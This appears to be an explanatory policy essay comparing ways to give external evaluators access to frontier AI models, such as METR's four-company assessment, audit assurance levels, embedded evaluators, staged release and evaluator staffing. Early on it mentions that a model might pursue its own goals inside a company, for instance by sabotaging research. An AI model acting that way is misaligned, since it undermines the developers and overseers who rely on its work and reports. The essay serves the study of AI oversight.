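Other arrangements work better for some dangers. A testing window just before launch does little about harm from a model that a company already uses internally, and evaluators with broader or longer access can address that harm better. But most of the alternatives don't give evaluators a reliable chance to test each new model before the public gets it, so they would work better alongside a guaranteed minimum than in its place.

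### Models in use before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares testing before release with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests make sense because the main danger is to the customer, whereas a powerful AI model can cause harm before it has any customers. Someone may steal it, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue its own goals inside the company, for instance by sabotaging research. A company can stop customers misusing a model by withdrawing it, but someone can still steal the model while the company keeps it.

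*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A window of 20 business days, or four weeks, ending at the announcement would have opened at least two weeks after internal use began.

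Some models may never be released, and a testing window that depends on release would not guarantee external evaluators any time with them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an unreleased model that Anthropic calls "Model 2". It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

METR thinks testing before release is probably still necessary, because it can prevent customers from using a model for cybercrime, for example. It also wants developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. A fixed window could meet much of this demand if it had to end before wide internal use instead of before the public launch, so METR's argument is mainly about when the window falls. Moving the window would still not help with harm during training, which Apollo Research's chief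 executive, Marius Hobbhahn, considers possible, according to Axios.

### METR's four-company assessment

In February 2026, METR began a pilot that did not depend on any model's release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had described a plan to assess each company as a whole, repeat the assessment periodically, and combine the results into public reports on the industry.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR then published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May.

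The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March, which happens to be 20 business days on the US federal calendar. This is probably the period METR's conclusions describe, so it doesn't show how long METR's staff worked. They had about two more months to finish the public report, time that evaluators usually don't have before a launch.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. They received a draft as notice a week before publication. But until a company approved the disclosure of its information, it could withdraw without the public being told, so the public can't know whether a fifth company started and withdrew. Companies could also redact their information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

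METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with these companies affected the report. It avoided inviting comparisons between them, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers could not tell from the report which of the four companies was most careful.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic company assessments "much more promising" for judging misalignment risk than tests of a single model at launch. METR was describing its own project to its supporters, but it gave a good reason. With broader evidence, it could put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

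METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. As of early December, it had not published a second four-company report, though in November it published a deeper assessment of Anthropic alone. The repeat may still happen, but if it doesn't, no company will have broken a promise, because the plan was tentative and companies take part voluntarily.

### Periodic audits of whole companies

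A more ambitious version of this idea comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to check companies' safety and security claims using non-public information, and to examine internal use of AI, information security and decision-making as well as models. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

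- *AAL-1* is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI.
- *AAL-2* gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
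- *AAL-3* and *AAL-4* are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

More testing days alone would not raise an audit's level. An evaluator who spends 60 days sending prompts to a model still has to trust what the company says about how it trained the model and uses it internally.

Company-wide reviews can uncover problems that no test of a model would reveal. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were not detailed enough.

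In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company privately estimated a factor just below two and thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Periodic audits can miss a new model or reach conclusions about it too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July but came out almost four months later, on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A testing window before each launch would not have covered the same internal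 evidence, but it would have produced findings before people started to use the model.

Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose combining periodic audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes, such as a new release or a serious incident. A review that has to finish before a release is a form of pre-release testing, and it could be just as rushed without a minimum period.

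### Continuing access during development

Evaluators with continuing access don't have to wait for a launch or the next audit. METR's six-member team at Anthropic can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a similar role for the consulting firm Accenture. These "embedded" evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the company's decisions and talk to its employees.

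Evaluators with access during development could notice a problem while it is still easy to fix. They could also build their tests around the model as it develops, so they would have less work left when the final checkpoint arrived. An outside team with 20 days would have to do much of this work after it received the model.

A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* suggested a simpler form of continuing access, in which at least one person at METR must be able to use a model once ten people at the company can. This rule would cover models that the company never releases, and it wouldn't require counting business days. But maintaining access takes work for the company. The same commenter recalled that it had been hard to keep a model running for METR while Anthropic was overhauling its infrastructure.

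Continuing access does not guarantee enough time with the final version. A team could work inside a company all year and still receive the final checkpoint two days before launch. Knowing the model's predecessors well would help, but late training can change a model's behaviour. The arrangement also covers only the organisations the company invites. A specialist in a risk that the embedded team doesn't study would still need a separate testing period.

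Independence is a further problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too thinly staffed, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, so the criticism was a prediction about that arrangement. METR has since published a disagreement with Anthropic, which counts against the strongest version of the criticism. Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement, but a company could also end any testing window it grants voluntarily.

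### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also release a model to a small group first, then to more customers, and let evaluators report between the stages. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 worked partly this way.

If a developer releases a model in stages, evaluators can see how real users try to misuse it and whether the safeguards hold. They can't learn that from a 20-day test before any release. If something goes wrong, fewer people have access than in a full release, and the developer can stop before the next stage.

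Staged release still exposes the first users, and anyone they could harm, to the risks before testing ends. It also fails for a model with downloadable weights, because the first recipients can share them. And it needs guaranteed testing time as much as a single launch does, because without a minimum length for each stage, a developer can move from preview to general release in two days.

### Guaranteed access after release

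Testing after release does not delay a launch, and it can continue for months. More organisations can take part. They test the version that people use, and they can test it again when someone develops a better scaffold.

External evaluators need more access than an ordinary customer account provides. According to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic planned to weaken Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development in ways that users could not see, then changed course. Under the original plan, an evaluator measuring the model's skill at AI research through the public product could have reported too low a score without knowing why. A useful guarantee would give evaluators access to the model's raw reasoning and to versions without safeguards, and would require the developer to disclose any hidden restrictions.

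If evaluators get access only after release, a model may cause harm before they have tested it. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but customers may already depend on it, and nobody can recall downloaded weights. Access after release is probably adequate for a minor update to a well-studied model but too late for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

### Could the minimum become the usual maximum?

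If a rule guarantees 20 business days, developers may schedule every launch for day 21. An evaluator who asks for six weeks would then have to explain why the official figure is not enough. No developer has operated under a guaranteed minimum, so there is no direct evidence of how often this would happen.

Most published windows are shorter than 20 business days, so evaluators would usually gain time even if developers never gave more than the minimum. They would lose time on unusual models that need longer study. A rule could limit that loss by letting evaluators request an extension for a stated reason, such as an unexplained result, and requiring the developer to publish any refusal. Brundage and colleagues similarly fear that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

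### Are there enough evaluators?

Suppose that five developers each make six major releases a year, and that one team tests each release for 20 business days. This takes 5 × 6 × 20 = 600 team-days. If a team works 240 days a year, two and a half teams could do it all. Other assumptions change the answer a lot:

| Who tests what | Team-days a year | Full-time teams |
|---|---|---|
| One team for each of the 30 releases | 600 | 2.5 |
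| Four specialist teams for each of the 30 releases | 2,400 | 10 |
| One team for each of the 10 most novel releases | 200 | 0.8 |
| Four specialist teams for each of the 10 most novel releases | 800 | 3.3 |

The four specialist teams correspond to the four risks that the EU Code requires signatories to consider. These averages assume evenly spaced launches. If all five developers launched in the same month, full coverage would need 20 specialist teams at once. The figures also include no time to develop new tests between launches.

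Alternatives such as audits need the same scarce evaluators as a fixed window. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included about 15 interviews. The assessment used roughly 140 person-days, equivalent to seven people working for 20 business days, to study one main question at one company. Limited staffing is therefore a good reason to reserve full windows for the most novel models, but not to prefer audits.

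Money for evaluation is becoming easier to find. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Finding and training experienced evaluators will take longer than raising the money. Some tests are also getting expensive. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

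### What if evaluators cannot publish or delay a launch?

A testing window can help even when the evaluator can neither delay a launch nor publish its findings, because the developer learns about problems and may fix them. But if the developer ignores a serious finding on day 18, it can launch on day 21 and the public will not know. Extra time lets the evaluator learn more, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to act on the findings.

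METR's publication terms with Anthropic have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether the findings depended on it.

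Secrecy can limit the value of even very deep access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for safety standards to develop if everyone relies on opaque judgment.

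The right to publish makes a short window more useful, since an evaluator can at least tell the public what it had no time to test. The power to delay a release matters most when the evaluator finds something dangerous or hasn't finished testing. None of the voluntary arrangements gives evaluators that power. Some of the bills before Congress could give it to a regulator, which would then need evaluators to have enough time to provide good evidence.

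METR's practice suggests that different kinds of access complement each other. After its four-company assessment, it still tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, before each was released. An embedded team with early access to every checkpoint may not need a fixed window, but outside specialists and government institutes still would.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to avoid upsetting companies because access is voluntary, and that this results in short testing windows. Evaluators with continuing access would still depend on the company if it could end that access at will. A binding minimum would at least stop the company from cutting testing short, provided that evaluators also had a right to access.
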